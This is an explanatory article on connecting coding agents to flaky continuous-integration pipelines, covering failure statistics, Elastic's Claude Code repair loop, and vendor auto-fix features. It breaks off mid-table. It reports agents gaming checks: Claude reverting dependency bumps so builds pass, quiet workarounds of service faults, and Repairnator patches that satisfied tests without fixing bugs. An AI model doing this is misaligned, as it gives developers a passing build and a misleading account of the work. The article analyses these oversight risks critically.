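# Using Coding Agents in Retry Loops on Flaky Continuous-Integration Pipelines: Reliability Gains and Hidden Risks

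## Flaky pipelines and the agents that retry them

Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests every proposed change to a piece of software, to catch faults before they reach everyone else's copy of the code. When a check fails, the change is often fine and the cause is something else, such as a stalled download, a machine that ran out of memory, or a test that depends on the time of day. Developers have long responded by running the same checks again. Some now leave this work to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read the error, then reruns the check or edits the code, and repeats the process until everything passes or it hits a limit. This retry loop saves people a lot of waiting, but it can also end in a pass while the fault is still there.

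### One pull request

When a developer fixes a bug in a Java library and opens a pull request (a proposed change that others can review before it joins the main code), the project's pipeline starts. The pipeline is the ordered set of jobs that CI runs on a change. One job compiles the code, another runs the tests, and another checks the formatting. Each job gets a runner, usually a virtual machine, which fetches the code and the packages it needs, runs the job's steps, and records their output in a log. One execution of the pipeline is called a build. If every required check passes, the build is green and the developer can merge the pull request, which adds the change to the main code. If a required check fails, the build is red and the merge normally has to wait.

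A build fails after a few minutes. The compile and formatting jobs have passed, but the test job has failed, and the end of its log shows that a connection to a package server timed out before any test started. The developer presses the rerun button without any change to the code. This time the runner reaches the server, the tests pass and the build succeeds.

That last point makes it a rerun. On GitHub Actions, the CI service of the code-hosting site GitHub, a rerun uses the same commit (saved version of the code) as the original run, according to GitHub's *Re-running workflows and jobs*. A developer can repeat the whole run, only the failed jobs or a single job, for 30 days and at most 50 times. The machine, the network, the clock and the order in which things finish may differ between runs, but the code stays the same, so an edit can't explain a changed result.

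A repair attempt is an edit by the agent followed by a new run. A passing build after one is harder to interpret, because the edit may have fixed the fault or the failure would have gone away anyway. Suppose an agent had met the timeout above, blamed one of the library's dependencies, and removed it. By the next run the package server is back, so the build passes and the removal seems correct, but the project has lost a dependency for no reason.

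*mergedog* (ezyang, 2026) describes a small program that takes outside contributors' changes through the pipeline of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and calls on Anthropic's model Claude when a check fails. Claude left the code alone in one pull request and edited it in another. The first had seven failures. Three builds had stopped on "Connection timed out" errors before compiling anything, one test had run past a 30-minute limit, and three jobs had hit a test failure that PyTorch's own triage tool already listed as flaky. Claude made no edit, based on the logs and on similar failures elsewhere. ezyang found the decision reasonable and merged the change despite the failed checks, without a rerun to confirm it. In the second pull request, a new documentation example, which the pipeline runs as a test, crashed under Python 3.14, and an import statement broke the formatting rules. Claude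 read for about four minutes and then edited two files. These edits were enough to get the change merged.

### What can turn a build red

A flaky failure is one that can disappear when the same code runs again. GitHub's *Reducing flaky builds by 18x* gives the example of a test that fails once in every 1,000 builds. The test passes during development and review, then fails on a teammate's branch a few hours after the merge. A pipeline with 1,000 such tests, each failing independently, would fail in about 63% of its builds (1 − 0.999^1000).

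A regression is a fault that the change under test introduced. The import statement in the PyTorch example is a trivial regression that would have failed the formatting check on every rerun, and only an edit could fix the failure.

An intermittent defect is a real fault in the product that shows only in some runs. One example comes from OpenStack, a family of open-source projects for running cloud services. In *Cross-Project Flakiness*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found one test that accounted for 201 flaky failures, the most of any test in their data, and was flaky in 16 OpenStack projects. According to the bug report, Nova, the component that manages virtual machines, failed to detach a storage volume during the test's cleanup, even after retries. The suspected cause is a change in Libvirt, a library that Nova relies on. Developers who asked for a rerun often got a passing build, but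 Nova still sometimes failed to detach the volume.

An infrastructure fault lies in what the tests run on: machines, network, caches, credentials, package servers. The timed-out connections in PyTorch's pipeline belong here.

"Flaky" describes how a failure behaves when the code runs again, whereas "regression", "intermittent defect" and "infrastructure fault" identify its source, so one failure can have two labels. The Nova failure is both flaky and a defect that a user might encounter. An expired access token is an infrastructure fault but not a flaky one, because every rerun will fail until somebody renews the token. A retry loop can hide a regression when a change introduces a race condition, a bug whose effect depends on which of two operations finishes first. The build may well pass on the second try, and its status then looks exactly as it would after recovery from a network timeout.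 *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reports that developers, too, sometimes dismissed a result as flaky and only later realised that their code had caused it.

### How common flaky builds are

The largest recent count is in Ge and Zhang's *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026). They collected about 4.9 million builds from 1,960 open-source Java projects between September 2023 and August 2024, and called a rerun build flaky if at least one of its jobs had both failed and succeeded on the same code.

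Their headline is that 3.2% of builds, 155,488 of them, had a rerun. Most of those have nothing to do with flakiness. GitHub holds back builds from first-time contributors until a maintainer approves them, and the approved run then counts as a second attempt. Ge and Zhang found 102,878 such cases and set them aside. That leaves 52,610 rerun builds, or about 1.1% of the total. Of these, 35,634 changed their outcome, which is 67.73%, and they came from 1,005 of the projects, just over half. (The abstract has 1,055 projects, but only 1,005 fits the 51.28% printed beside it.)

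The 67.73% mostly measures how well developers guess which failures are flaky, because they rerun the builds they already suspect. It is not the flaky share of all red builds. For ten of the projects, Ge and Zhang also reran the failed jobs themselves, up to ten times each, to train a detector of flaky failures. The flaky share of failed jobs in these projects ranged from 1.2% to 31.7%. Pooling the ten gives about 7%, or 11% without the largest project, which had very few flaky failures. The sample is only ten projects and the spread is wide, but if an agent had rerun every failed job in them, roughly nine in ten of those jobs would have been rerun needlessly.

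Flaky tests accounted for 65% of the flaky failures, network problems for 15.8%, trouble fetching dependencies for 6.3%, and what Ge and Zhang call external environment inconsistency for 4.7%. Eleven smaller categories, such as exhausted memory and rate limits on outside services, made up the rest. The categories are based on the error message, so they overlap somewhat. For example, more than half of the dependency failures whose cause Ge and Zhang list were due to network problems.

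A rerun cleared all 15 of the network failures that they inspected by hand, but only two of the 35 external environment failures. Sixteen of those 35 failures came from breaking a project rule, for example because the pull request lacked a required label or was still a draft, and 12 were authentication failures. Somebody had to add the label or refresh the token before the same code could pass. These failures count as flaky by the definition because the code never changed, but a loop that only reruns would continue until its budget ran out. Editing the code would not help either.

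Ge and Zhang also measured how long people waited, from the start of the first run to the end of the last rerun. The mean was 19 hours and the median 2 hours, compared with 0.3 hours and 2 minutes for builds without a rerun. Their total of about 2.97 million hours averages 56 hours across the 52,610 builds and 19 only across all 155,488, so the reported mean seems to include the approval cases after all. Subtracting the approval waits, which they report separately, leaves roughly 18 hours per build, so the mean hardly changes, although the median might.

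Computing time explains only part of the delay. The jobs in a rerun build used a mean of 5 hours of machine time and a median of 1.7, and separate jobs can run in parallel. Much of the remaining delay is probably time spent waiting for a person to respond, as when a build fails in the evening and nobody looks at it until morning. An agent that responds within minutes would shorten that wait even if its diagnosis were no better than a person's.

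Google's figures from a decade ago are still cited, and they sound far worse. Micco reported that about 84% of pass-to-fail transitions in Google's tests run after a change was submitted involved a flaky test. Only 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result at the time, though almost 16% of tests had some flakiness. These figures are compatible because most changes break nothing, so even a low rate of random failures can outnumber the real new ones. The 84% figure is a poor guide to how many red builds are false alarms today, because it counts transitions of individual tests at one company in 2016, and a flaky test can also fail because of a real fault. It does explain why Google and others automated reruns long before they had agents.

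### From rerun rules to agents

The simplest automation is a fixed rule. At Google, a developer could mark a test as flaky, and the system then reported a failure only after three in a row. Micco acknowledged that under this rule a 15-minute test takes 45 minutes to confirm a real failure, and that developers lose the incentive to repair a test that rarely fails three times in a row. *Practical Pipeline-Aware Regression Test Optimization for Continuous Integration* (2025) describes a more selective rule used in industry, which reruns a failing test if the team's system detects a possible infrastructure issue or if the test has been flaky before.

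GitHub extended the idea for its own main codebase, where 1 commit in 11 had at least one red build because of a flaky test. Its system reran each failed test under three different conditions, kept the build green if the failure proved flaky, and recorded the failure. Once a test had disrupted enough people's work, the system opened an issue and assigned it to whoever had most recently changed the relevant code. The share of commits with a red build from a flaky test fell to 1 in 200. The system used no language model, and a team whose only problem is flaky tests may not need one.

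A rule like this can't change the code. Researchers had been working separately on software that could, in a field called automated program repair. The best-known attempt to use it on live pipelines was Repairnator, a bot that ran in 2017 and 2018. It monitored builds of open-source Java projects on Travis CI, another CI service. When a build had a failing test, it fetched the code, tried to reproduce the failure on its own machines, and then ran repair algorithms that searched for a small patch, such as a different condition in an if-statement, that would make all the tests pass.

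*How to Design a Program Repair Bot?* (Urli, Yu and colleagues, 2018) reports that in its first year the bot encountered 11,523 builds with test failures and could reproduce 30.82% of them. Missing dependencies and mismatched environments kept it from reproducing many of the others. Flaky tests were another obstacle, since a test that had failed on Travis CI could pass by chance on the bot's machine, leaving nothing to repair. The bot found patches for 15 bugs, but the team rejected all the patches as overfitting because they satisfied the tests without correcting the fault. One replaced a check for a missing value with a condition that was always true.

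*Repairnator patches programs automatically* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2019) reports that over the following six months the bot drafted 102 patches from 6,173 failures. The team proposed 12 of them to the projects' developers, who merged five. The bot produced the first of these five, in January 2018, ten minutes after it noticed the failure. A team member checked the patch, and the project's developer merged it 35 minutes later. A person screened every patch before it went out. The team submitted the patches under the name of an invented junior engineer because it expected developers to be harder on a bot. Fewer than one in a thousand failures led to a merged patch, and Monperrus and colleagues wrote that this was no serious relief to developers.

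Repairnator handled only failing tests in Java projects that used one particular build tool. A coding agent can read the log of any job, whether that job compiles code, checks formatting or downloads packages. It can then search the repository for the cause and write an edit in whatever language the project uses. It can also conclude that the code is fine, as Claude did with the seven PyTorch failures. Unlike the older tools, an agent can choose between rerunning, editing and stopping. A fixed rule could not edit, and Repairnator started looking for a patch as soon as it had reproduced a failure.

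Companies now sell automated repair of failed CI runs as an ordinary feature. In July, GitHub (2026) added a "Fix with Copilot" option to failed checks in its mobile app. The agent investigates, opens a new pull request on top of the failing one and asks the developer to review it. An OpenAI guide describes how to set up its agent Codex to start when a run fails, edit the code, rerun the tests and open a pull request. According to Anthropic's documentation, the auto-fix feature of its coding agent, Claude Code, watches a pull request and pushes a fix if Claude is confident of one, asks the user if a request is ambiguous, and otherwise notes that no change is needed.

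The old rules are still useful alongside agents, though. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene et al., 2026) describes FlowAgent, which Google runs on test failures across the company. Before the agent reads any logs, two filters use Google's records to discard failures in tests already known to be flaky and in tests that were failing before the change.

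## How to connect an agent to a failing pipeline

A coding agent needs four things to work on a red build: an event to start it, a copy of the code, some record of what went wrong, and permission to put an edit somewhere. How a team supplies these determines how much the agent can find out and what it can do about a failure that needs no edit.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose the test job for the Java library from the previous section fails this time because a search returned two results instead of the expected three.

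The agent's loop can start from a later step in the failing pipeline, a second workflow that waits for the pipeline to finish, a subscription to pull request events, or a developer clicking a button. Some agents poll for changes at intervals. GitHub's command-line tool now has a command that lets an agent wait for a pull request event instead. When the loop starts, the agent has a job name, a branch and a commit. The event covers only one pull request, even if a shared server outage made five others fail in the same minute.

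Next the agent fetches the log and the diff, which lists the lines that the pull request changes. Here the log gives the name of the test, the expected and actual results, and the line where the test stopped. It rarely includes the state of the machine. If the runner was short of memory, or another job was using most of its processor, the log may show only a timeout or a missing result. Operators keep data on machine health in monitoring systems that a coding agent can't query unless somebody gives it access. The agent also needs access to see the test's history, which Google's filters check before FlowAgent starts, and other people's builds, which Claude could look at in the PyTorch case.

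The agent then has to explain the failure. The change may have dropped a search result, or the test may have run before the search index finished updating. If the agent's credentials allow it to rerun the job, it can easily test the second explanation. Without that permission, it has to edit something or give up.

The agent edits its own copy of the repository, where it can read every file. It can find out what the code is meant to do only where somebody wrote that down in a test, a comment or the documentation. If the code returns two results and the test expects three, the agent can't tell from the log whether the code or the test is wrong.

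After editing the code, the agent usually runs the failed task on its own machine, where a single test may take seconds when the full pipeline takes an hour. A pass doesn't show that the edit was necessary, but the agent can also run the task once before editing. If the unedited code passes, the failure was flaky or came from the original runner. The local run leaves out jobs for other operating systems or processors, and any test that needs a server the agent can't reach.

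Then the agent pushes its commit, and the full pipeline runs on the new version, normally with a fresh runner for each job. If the build passes, the loop ends. Otherwise, the agent starts over, until it reaches a limit or asks a person for help.

### Elastic's loop on Buildkite

*CI/CD pipelines with agentic AI*, from the cloud service team at the search-software company Elastic, includes most of the script and prompt for such a loop. The team keeps its code in one large repository with about 500 actively updated dependencies. A bot named Renovate opens a pull request for each newer version it finds. In about six months, these pull requests updated 41% of the dependencies.

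The team had set these pull requests to merge automatically once the integration tests passed, but many didn't pass. Some new versions no longer compiled with Elastic's code, and others kept the same interface but behaved differently. For example, version 3.8.4 of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates distributed programs, added access restrictions to the operation that checks whether an entry exists. An engineer had to interrupt other work for each broken build.

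Elastic considered the ready-made Copilot and Claude Code integrations but found them less flexible. It wanted to give the agent the exact error and let it rerun the failed build tasks, including ones that depend on internal services. So the team added a copy of the normal build step, with Claude Code in control, to its pipeline on Buildkite, a CI service. The added step starts a script, with a four-hour limit, only if the normal step failed. It runs only on AMD64 processors to save time and tokens, because a fix that works there will probably work on the ARM64 machines too.

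The script collects credentials for Claude and GitHub, clones the repository and prepares the machine as it would for an ordinary build. It then tries to download the logs that Gradle, the project's build tool, wrote during the failed step. In the prompt, the team directs Claude to these logs and lets it skip the initial build if they contain enough information. The team requires Claude to run the build commands to find out what fails only if the logs are missing. Skipping the initial build saves a lot of time, but Claude then doesn't check whether the unedited code still fails, so it may start repairing a failure that would no longer occur.

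Claude Code accepts a list of tools that the agent may use. Elastic's list includes reading and editing files, searching and fetching web pages, and shell commands for Git, Gradle and file permissions. The team calls this list key for safety because it limits what Claude can do, but the published version also contains the plain entry "Bash", which allows any shell command and makes the narrower shell entries redundant. Claude is therefore limited only by what the machine and its credentials allow, which include a GitHub token for pushing commits.

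Before Claude starts, the script stops two automatic processes that could interfere with the repair. The first is Renovate, which rebases its branches onto main whenever main changes. Each rebase cancelled the running build, often while Claude was verifying a fix with a long Gradle task. The script now adds a "stop-updating" label to the pull request, which stops Renovate from rebasing the branch. The branch then falls behind main, so if the repaired pull request waits a week for review, its passing build applies to week-old main code.

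The other setting is auto-merge, which merges a pull request once its required checks pass. GitHub could then merge Claude's edit before anyone has read it, so the script turns auto-merge off for the pull request and aborts if that fails.

The goal in the prompt is a successful build. Claude must work on the failing Gradle subtasks before trying the full build, follow the team's conventions in CLAUDE.md, change only what the fix requires, and commit each fix separately. It also writes its plans, actions and command output to a log file, which the script copies into the Buildkite output so that engineers can follow the work live. If a push fails because of authentication, Claude waits one minute and tries again, then five, then ten. The prompt has no comparable instruction for other transient problems, such as a test or download that fails once and then works.

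Claude ends its log with "SUCCESSFUL FIX" or "FAILED FIX", and on success it pushes the commits to the pull request's branch. The script searches for the success phrase and labels the pull request accordingly, so the label reflects only Claude's own judgment of whether the fix worked. A search of the whole log could also match a plan in which Claude mentioned the phrase. The published command omits the name of the file to search, probably through a mistake in preparing the article.

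The push leads to a better test because every new commit restarts the whole pipeline. Claude runs again only if the new build fails, and it starts a new session with a fresh clone. It can read its earlier commits but doesn't remember why it made them. The published script doesn't count these rounds, and the four-hour limit applies to each one separately, so a team that copies the script may want to add an overall limit.

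### Elastic's first month

Between 22 July and 22 August, when the system covered 45% of the dependencies, Elastic counted 24 broken pull requests that the system had fixed and 22 commits by Claude. The team estimates that this saved 20 days of development work.

That comes to a little over 0.8 days per pull request, which seems high for repairs that the team describes as usually self-contained. The estimate may include time lost to interrupting an engineer, but Elastic doesn't explain how it was made. Elastic also doesn't say how many pull requests Claude tried and failed to fix, so we can't calculate a success rate from the 24. The team says failed attempts often helped whoever took over by narrowing the search.

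The commit count is odd too. Claude was supposed to make at least one commit per fix, yet there are fewer commits than fixed pull requests. Perhaps Elastic counted the commits after merging, when several can become one under another author's name. Some failures may also have disappeared when Claude reran the task, leaving it nothing to commit, but the script could still have applied the success label.

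Early on, Claude tended to fix a broken version bump by reverting it. The build then passes, but the pull request no longer makes the update Renovate opened it for. A reviewer who looks only for skipped or loosened tests would miss this, because no test has changed. Elastic added a prompt rule telling Claude never to downgrade a dependency relative to the main branch and to prefer failing instead.

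The rule as worded still allows the agent to undo the bump, because doing so returns the dependency to the version on the main branch, not to an older one. Claude may well understand what the team meant, but a script that enforced the rule would have to compare the final version with the one Renovate proposed, which would take only a few lines of code.

Elastic also watched "with awe" as Claude worked around transient problems in the services that support its builds. This probably helped the engineer waiting on the pull request, but the people who run the service may never hear about the fault. Claude's action log should contain some trace of it, but the label on the pull request shows only a successful fix. If the workaround went into a commit, it could stay in the code long after the service recovered. Elastic gives no example, so it isn't clear how often either problem occurred.

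The team planned to extend the system to all of Renovate's pull requests and possibly to everyone else's. They found Claude lazy without explicit rules in the conventions file, and they credit much of its improvement to that file. Engineers added a rule there whenever they saw Claude do something they didn't want.

### Repair features from OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic

A team that doesn't want to write its own script can start from a vendor's version. Vendors' versions differ most in what triggers the agent.

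OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* contains the current version of its example workflow for Codex on GitHub Actions. The workflow starts whenever the main CI workflow fails. It does not check whether the test is known to be flaky, whether other branches have the same failure, or whether a rerun would pass. If a developer reruns the failed job while Codex is working and the job passes, Codex continues anyway and may open a pull request after the problem has gone.

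GitHub's Copilot works on a failing pipeline only when a person asks it to. According to GitHub's *One-click fixes for failing Actions with Copilot cloud agent*, a developer on a business plan can click "Fix with Copilot" on the failed job's log page. GitHub extended the button to individual subscribers in June, according to *Fix with Copilot for failing Actions now in Pro, Pro+, and Max* (2026). GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* says a developer can also ask Copilot to fix failing tests in a comment, unless the pull request comes from a fork (somebody else's copy of the repository). Requiring a person to start the fix screens out some flaky failures, since a developer who recognises a network timeout will probably rerun the job instead.

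With Claude Code, the developer turns on auto-fix once for each pull request. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* explains that Claude then receives every failed check and new review comment on that pull request. Claude can't react by itself to a merge conflict caused by changes to the main branch, because GitHub sends no event for that.

#### What the agent has to work with

OpenAI's example gives Codex the name of the failed workflow and the commit, but not the log. Codex is prompted to run the project's tests to reproduce the failure, make the smallest change that lets them pass, and run them again. The first run checks the unedited code, a step that Elastic's loop can skip. This approach works less well if the failure was in a formatting job or occurred only on Windows, because the tests may then pass and leave Codex with no error to investigate. OpenAI expects teams to adapt the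 commands, and adding the log would be a sensible change. The job's GitHub token only allows reading the repository, so Codex couldn't use it to rerun the failed job.

Copilot works on a cloud machine where it can run the project's tests and its linter, a program that checks code for style errors and common mistakes. Claude Code's auto-fix also runs in the cloud by default, on an Anthropic virtual machine with limited network access. A test that needs a company's internal server will normally fail there even if the code is correct. An administrator can change the network settings or run the sessions on the company's own machines, which is closer to what Elastic built.

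#### Where the fix goes

Codex's edit goes into a separate pull request that targets the failing branch. OpenAI has changed how the workflow creates that pull request. In OpenAI's *Auto-fix CI failures with Codex* and the recipe it was adapted from, *Use Codex CLI to automatically fix CI failures* (2025), a single job with write access to the repository ran the agent and opened the pull request. The 2025 recipe also put the OpenAI key in that job's environment, where any build script or test could read it. OpenAI has since archived the recipe with a warning not to copy this arrangement.

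The current workflow has two jobs. The first runs Codex with read access and saves the edit as a patch file. The second applies the patch and opens the pull request without receiving the OpenAI key. GitHub uses a similar split in Agentic Workflows, its feature for running coding agents inside GitHub Actions. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that a team loses this protection if it gives the agent direct write permission.

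OpenAI's rewrite made the workflow safer but removed a useful check. The old versions ran the tests again after Codex finished and opened a pull request only if the tests passed. The new version opens a pull request whenever the patch isn't empty, even if Codex's last test run failed. A team can restore the check by adding a third job between the other two to test the patch, without giving it the key or write access.

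Copilot used to open a separate pull request for its fix. Its log-page button and comment command now push to the existing branch, while the mobile app version still opens a new pull request. Claude Code also pushes to the existing branch. Pushing there is quicker, but it mixes the fix with the developer's own commits, making it harder to review or discard separately.

GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so a person must approve the pipeline run after Copilot pushes, unless an administrator has turned off that requirement. By default, Copilot therefore goes through the loop once and then waits for approval.

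Claude Code can have effects outside the code. It may use the developer's own GitHub account to reply to review comments, with a label that identifies the reply as Claude's. Some teams use tools that deploy infrastructure when a certain comment appears on a pull request. Anthropic warns that one of Claude's replies could trigger these tools and suggests leaving auto-fix off in repositories that use them.

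#### When it stops

The Codex workflow ends after one patch. But if the main CI workflow also runs on the new pull request and fails, nothing in OpenAI's file prevents Codex from starting again on its own branch. Copilot stops after its push and requests the developer's review.

Claude Code keeps watching the pull request until somebody turns auto-fix off. Anthropic's documentation gives no limit on how many fixes Claude may push, though Claude asks before acting on a review comment that would affect the architecture. Claude's notes on events that need no change stay in the session, so a reviewer who reads only the pull request won't know that Claude dismissed a red check as harmless.

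OpenAI has also written a skill, or set of instructions, called *babysit-pr*, which treats a rerun as a separate response from a fix. Codex keeps polling a pull request until somebody merges or closes it. According to the summary in *PR Babysitter*, another copy of the skill, Codex fixes failures that the branch caused and reruns likely flaky ones up to three times. It asks the developer for help if the reruns don't work, or if it meets an infrastructure problem, a missing permission or an ambiguity that it can't safely resolve. Codex keeps watching after the build passes because a reviewer may still leave a comment.

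With GitHub's Agent Merge feature, Copilot watches a pull request and automatically fixes whatever blocks the merge, including failed workflows and merge conflicts.

#### Who merges

Elastic's engineers merge the repaired pull requests themselves, and OpenAI and GitHub ask a person to review each fix. Since September, administrators on GitHub have been able to relax this by letting Copilot approve pull requests, though the option is off by default according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Elastic's script turns off auto-merge, but Anthropic's documentation does not include this step. If a repository automatically merges any pull request whose checks pass, a push from Claude could complete the merge without a review.

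| Design | Trigger | Where the fix lands | Stopping rule | Who merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic's Buildkite loop | A failed build step | The existing branch | Green build or failed repair; four hours per round | An engineer, with auto-merge off |
| OpenAI's Codex workflow | Every failed run of the main CI workflow | A separate pull request onto the failing branch | One patch per failed run | A person merges the repair, then the original change |
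| OpenAI's babysit-pr skill | A developer asks Codex to watch a pull request | The existing branch | Pull request merged or closed, or help needed | Left to the project |
| Fix with Copilot | A developer's click | The existing branch; a new pull request from the mobile app | One fix, then a request for review | The developer, after review |
| Claude Code auto-fix | A failed check or review comment, once a developer turns it on | The existing branch | Runs until turned off; asks if a request is ambiguous | The developer, or auto-merge if it is on |

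The package-server timeout from the previous section would be a good test of these designs, because the right response is to rerun the job and edit nothing. Codex would probably do that under babysit-pr. In OpenAI's example workflow, if the server had recovered, the tests would pass on the unedited code and Codex should produce no patch. The original build would still stay red until somebody reran it. If the server was still down, the job would probably fail while installing packages, before Codex started. Claude Code might correctly decide that no change was necessary, but Anthropic's documentation doesn't list a rerun among Claude Code's responses. In Elastic's loop, Claude could find that the build now works and report a successful fix despite having nothing to push. The pipeline restarts only after a new commit, so the pull request could end up with a success label and a red build.

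## How to tell a flaky failure from a real one

Before an agent edits anything, it has to choose between rerunning the job, repairing the code and calling a person. A rerun makes sense if the cause will probably be gone by the next run, as with the package-server timeout, while a repair makes sense if the fault is in the repository. A person has to handle the rest: a token the agent can't renew, a full disk on a machine it can't reach, or a failure it can't explain.

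Trunk's *Autofix CI Failures* includes a recommended prompt for agents that use Trunk's service for collecting test results. Under this prompt, the agent should fix the bug if the commit introduced one, open a pull request that skips the test if the test is flaky, and do nothing if it isn't confident of either. Doing nothing is a sensible default, but the prompt doesn't mention rerunning, so an agent that wrongly judges a test flaky can propose skipping one that works.

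### What the log can settle

Some log messages are specific enough to act on. *On the Diagnosis of Flaky Job Failures* (Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam, 2025) sorted failures at the telecommunications company TELUS into 46 categories by searching the logs for 51 text patterns. "Exit code 137", for example, meant that a container had run out of memory. On 358 failures not used to write the patterns, the patterns matched 82%, and 99% of the matches were correct. However, reruns had already shown that all of these failures were flaky. The patterns are good at identifying the cause of a flaky failure, which is easier than telling a flaky failure from a regression.

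The apparent cause of a failure can also be misleading. At TELUS, an error looking up a server's address sometimes hid a deeper infrastructure fault, and developers had to guess whether to send the ticket to the network team or the infrastructure team. A ticket could wait up to 48 hours, and longer if it went to the wrong team. An agent that asks for human help therefore also has to work out which team to contact.

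The table combines these findings with the remedies that Ge and Zhang recorded for flaky builds.

| Log signature | First action | Is the log alone ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|
| Connection timeout before any test starts | Rerun | Seldom, unless the change touched addresses or network settings |
| A test runs past its time limit | Rerun, then try the same test on the main branch | Yes: a slow machine and a new deadlock look alike |
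| Expired or rejected credential | Ask its owner to renew it, then rerun | Sometimes: the run may lack the credential by design |
| Full disk | Clean the disk or ask its operator to, then rerun | Sometimes: the change may write far more data than before |
| Exit code 137 | Rerun once | Yes: a busy machine, a low memory limit or a new memory leak |
| Failed assertion in changed code | Investigate and repair | Somewhat: the test may have been flaky before the change |
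| Failed assertion in untouched code | Try the same test on the main branch | Yes: a flaky test, a side effect of the change or an older fault |

Compiler errors can be flaky too, even though they look like the clearest sign of a mistake in the change. Of the 25 flaky compilation failures that Ge and Zhang inspected, nine came from corrupted or stale caches and seven from network problems. An agent that blamed the change for such an error would start rewriting correct code.

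### Signals beyond the log

The easiest extra signal to get is the history of the same test. In *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023) studied Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. They calculated each test's flake rate, the share of the previous 35 builds in which it had flaked. The rate was above zero for 87.9% of flaky tests, but also for 45.3% of tests that had just revealed a real fault. A history of flakiness is therefore a reason to suspect that a failure is flaky, but a poor reason to ignore the failure.

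Another clue is whether the failing test runs any of the changed code. The tool DeFlaker checks this by comparing test results with code coverage, a record of which lines each test runs. If a test passed before the change, fails after it and runs none of the changed lines, the change probably didn't cause the failure. Haben and colleagues couldn't use this signal because Chromium mixes several languages and collecting coverage there takes a lot of resources. An agent without coverage data can compare the diff with the stack trace, the list of function calls that led to the error. Both methods can miss a changed configuration file or dependency version, which may break a test without appearing among the lines it runs.

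#### Similar failures in the past

Developers often recognise a flaky failure because they have seen the same error before. Alshammari, Ammann and colleagues (2024), in *230,439 Test Failures Later*, tested how well a program can do this. They used 80,530 flaky failures from 22 Java projects and 149,909 real ones, which they produced by planting small faults in the code and keeping only the failures that recurred in all 20 reruns. Two failures matched if they had the same exception type and the same relevant lines of the stack trace.

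The flaky failures were very repetitive, with only 763 distinct ones among the 80,530, but real faults often leave the same trace as flaky ones. Only 46% of the flaky failures matched another flaky failure and no real one, while 6% of the real failures matched a flaky one. The results varied a lot by project. In WildFly, an application server, matching dismissed none of the 4,364 real failures. In Apache HttpCore, a networking library, it would have dismissed 26% of the real failures and recognised none of the flaky ones.

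How well an error type separates flaky failures from real ones depends largely on how specific it is. UnknownHostException, which Java reports when it can't find a server's address, was flaky in 9,054 of 9,369 cases, although in three projects it occurred only in real failures. AssertionError, which usually means only that a test got the wrong result, appeared in 29,024 flaky failures and 19,727 real ones. A method that compared the words in each log with those from all the project's tests did much better, mislabeling only about 1% of the real failures as flaky. But Alshammari and colleagues split the failures into training and test data without regard to time, so near-copies of a failure could land in both. A new kind of failure would probably be harder to classify.

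#### Many failures at once

Flaky tests often fail in clusters that share a cause, according to *Systemic Flakiness* (2025). The cause may lie outside the tests. In July 2021, such problems affected roughly 10% of the builds of SAP's HANA database. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (Berndt, Nochta and Bach, 2023) filtered out affected builds by keeping only those in which more than 99% of the tests had passed.

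That filter is fine for cleaning research data but would be risky in a retry loop, because a regression in shared code also breaks many tests together. In one Chromium build, the pipeline attributed 579 test failures to a real fault. A better check is whether unrelated pull requests are failing in the same way at the same time.

#### The state of the machine

Coding agents usually lack data on the state of the machine, and it may be worth giving them this data. In *A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe SCOUT, a system they built for PingCAP, the company that develops the TiDB database. SCOUT estimates the chance that a rerun will pass, using measurements from the two minutes before the failure, such as processor load, disk delays and time spent waiting for locks.

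In a trial on TiDB with injected faults, SCOUT's machine data scored 0.623 at ranking flaky failures above persistent ones, and short error messages scored 0.561. Random guessing would score about 0.57, because 194 of the 341 failures were flaky. The error messages were therefore no better than guessing, and the machine data was only modestly better.

### GitHub's varied reruns

Reruns give more information if the conditions change in a planned way. Before 2020, GitHub's CI compared builds of identical code and retried failed tests later in the same build, but the two methods together identified only 25% of flaky failures. An ordinary retry runs under nearly the same conditions, so a test that fails because it's a leap year will fail again two minutes later.

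The system GitHub introduced in 2020 reran each failed test in three ways:

- **In the same process.** The machine, database and running program stayed the same. A pass pointed to randomness or a race condition.
- **In the same process, with the clock moved forward.** A pass pointed to a wrong assumption about time, for example that February always has 28 days.
- **On a different machine with a fresh database.** A pass here after failures in the other two pointed to test order or to data left behind by another test.

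GitHub reported that this identified 90% of flaky failures but didn't explain how it counted the ones the system missed. The results also gave whoever repaired the test a first guess at the cause. An agent with permission to start jobs could run the same experiment before it edits anything. It would still need to be careful when a test passes on a rerun in the same process, because the race condition could be in the product rather than the test.

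### FlakeDetector

Ge and Zhang's FlakeDetector combines several of these signals. They trained it on the ten projects whose failed jobs they reran. They labelled a failure flaky if the job passed in any rerun, whether a developer's or one of up to ten automatic ones, and non-flaky otherwise.

The automatic reruns added only 83 flaky jobs. Ge and Zhang then read the logs of 50 jobs that had failed all ten times and judged four of them, or 8%, to be flaky. About 57,000 jobs had the non-flaky label. If 8% of those were flaky, there would be about 4,600 hidden flaky failures, more than the 4,193 in the labelled set. With a sample of only 50, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Even at 2%, some of the detector's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels.

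The detector has two parts. The log part keeps the error lines, removes details such as timestamps and web addresses, and finds the most similar logs from earlier jobs. It then estimates the chance of flakiness from how similar those logs are and how Ge and Zhang had labelled them. The other part makes its own estimate from the number of lines changed, the project's recent failure rate, the number of jobs running at once, and a trust score for the developer who made the commit. A weighted average of the two estimates gives the verdict. Ge and Zhang always trained on earlier jobs and tested on later ones, as a team would have to in practice.

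FlakeDetector was compared with an earlier log-based detector from work at the games company Ubisoft. Precision is the share of failures labeled flaky that were actually flaky, recall is the share of flaky failures that the detector identified, and F1 combines the two in a single score.

| Detector, average over ten projects | Precision | Recall | F1 |
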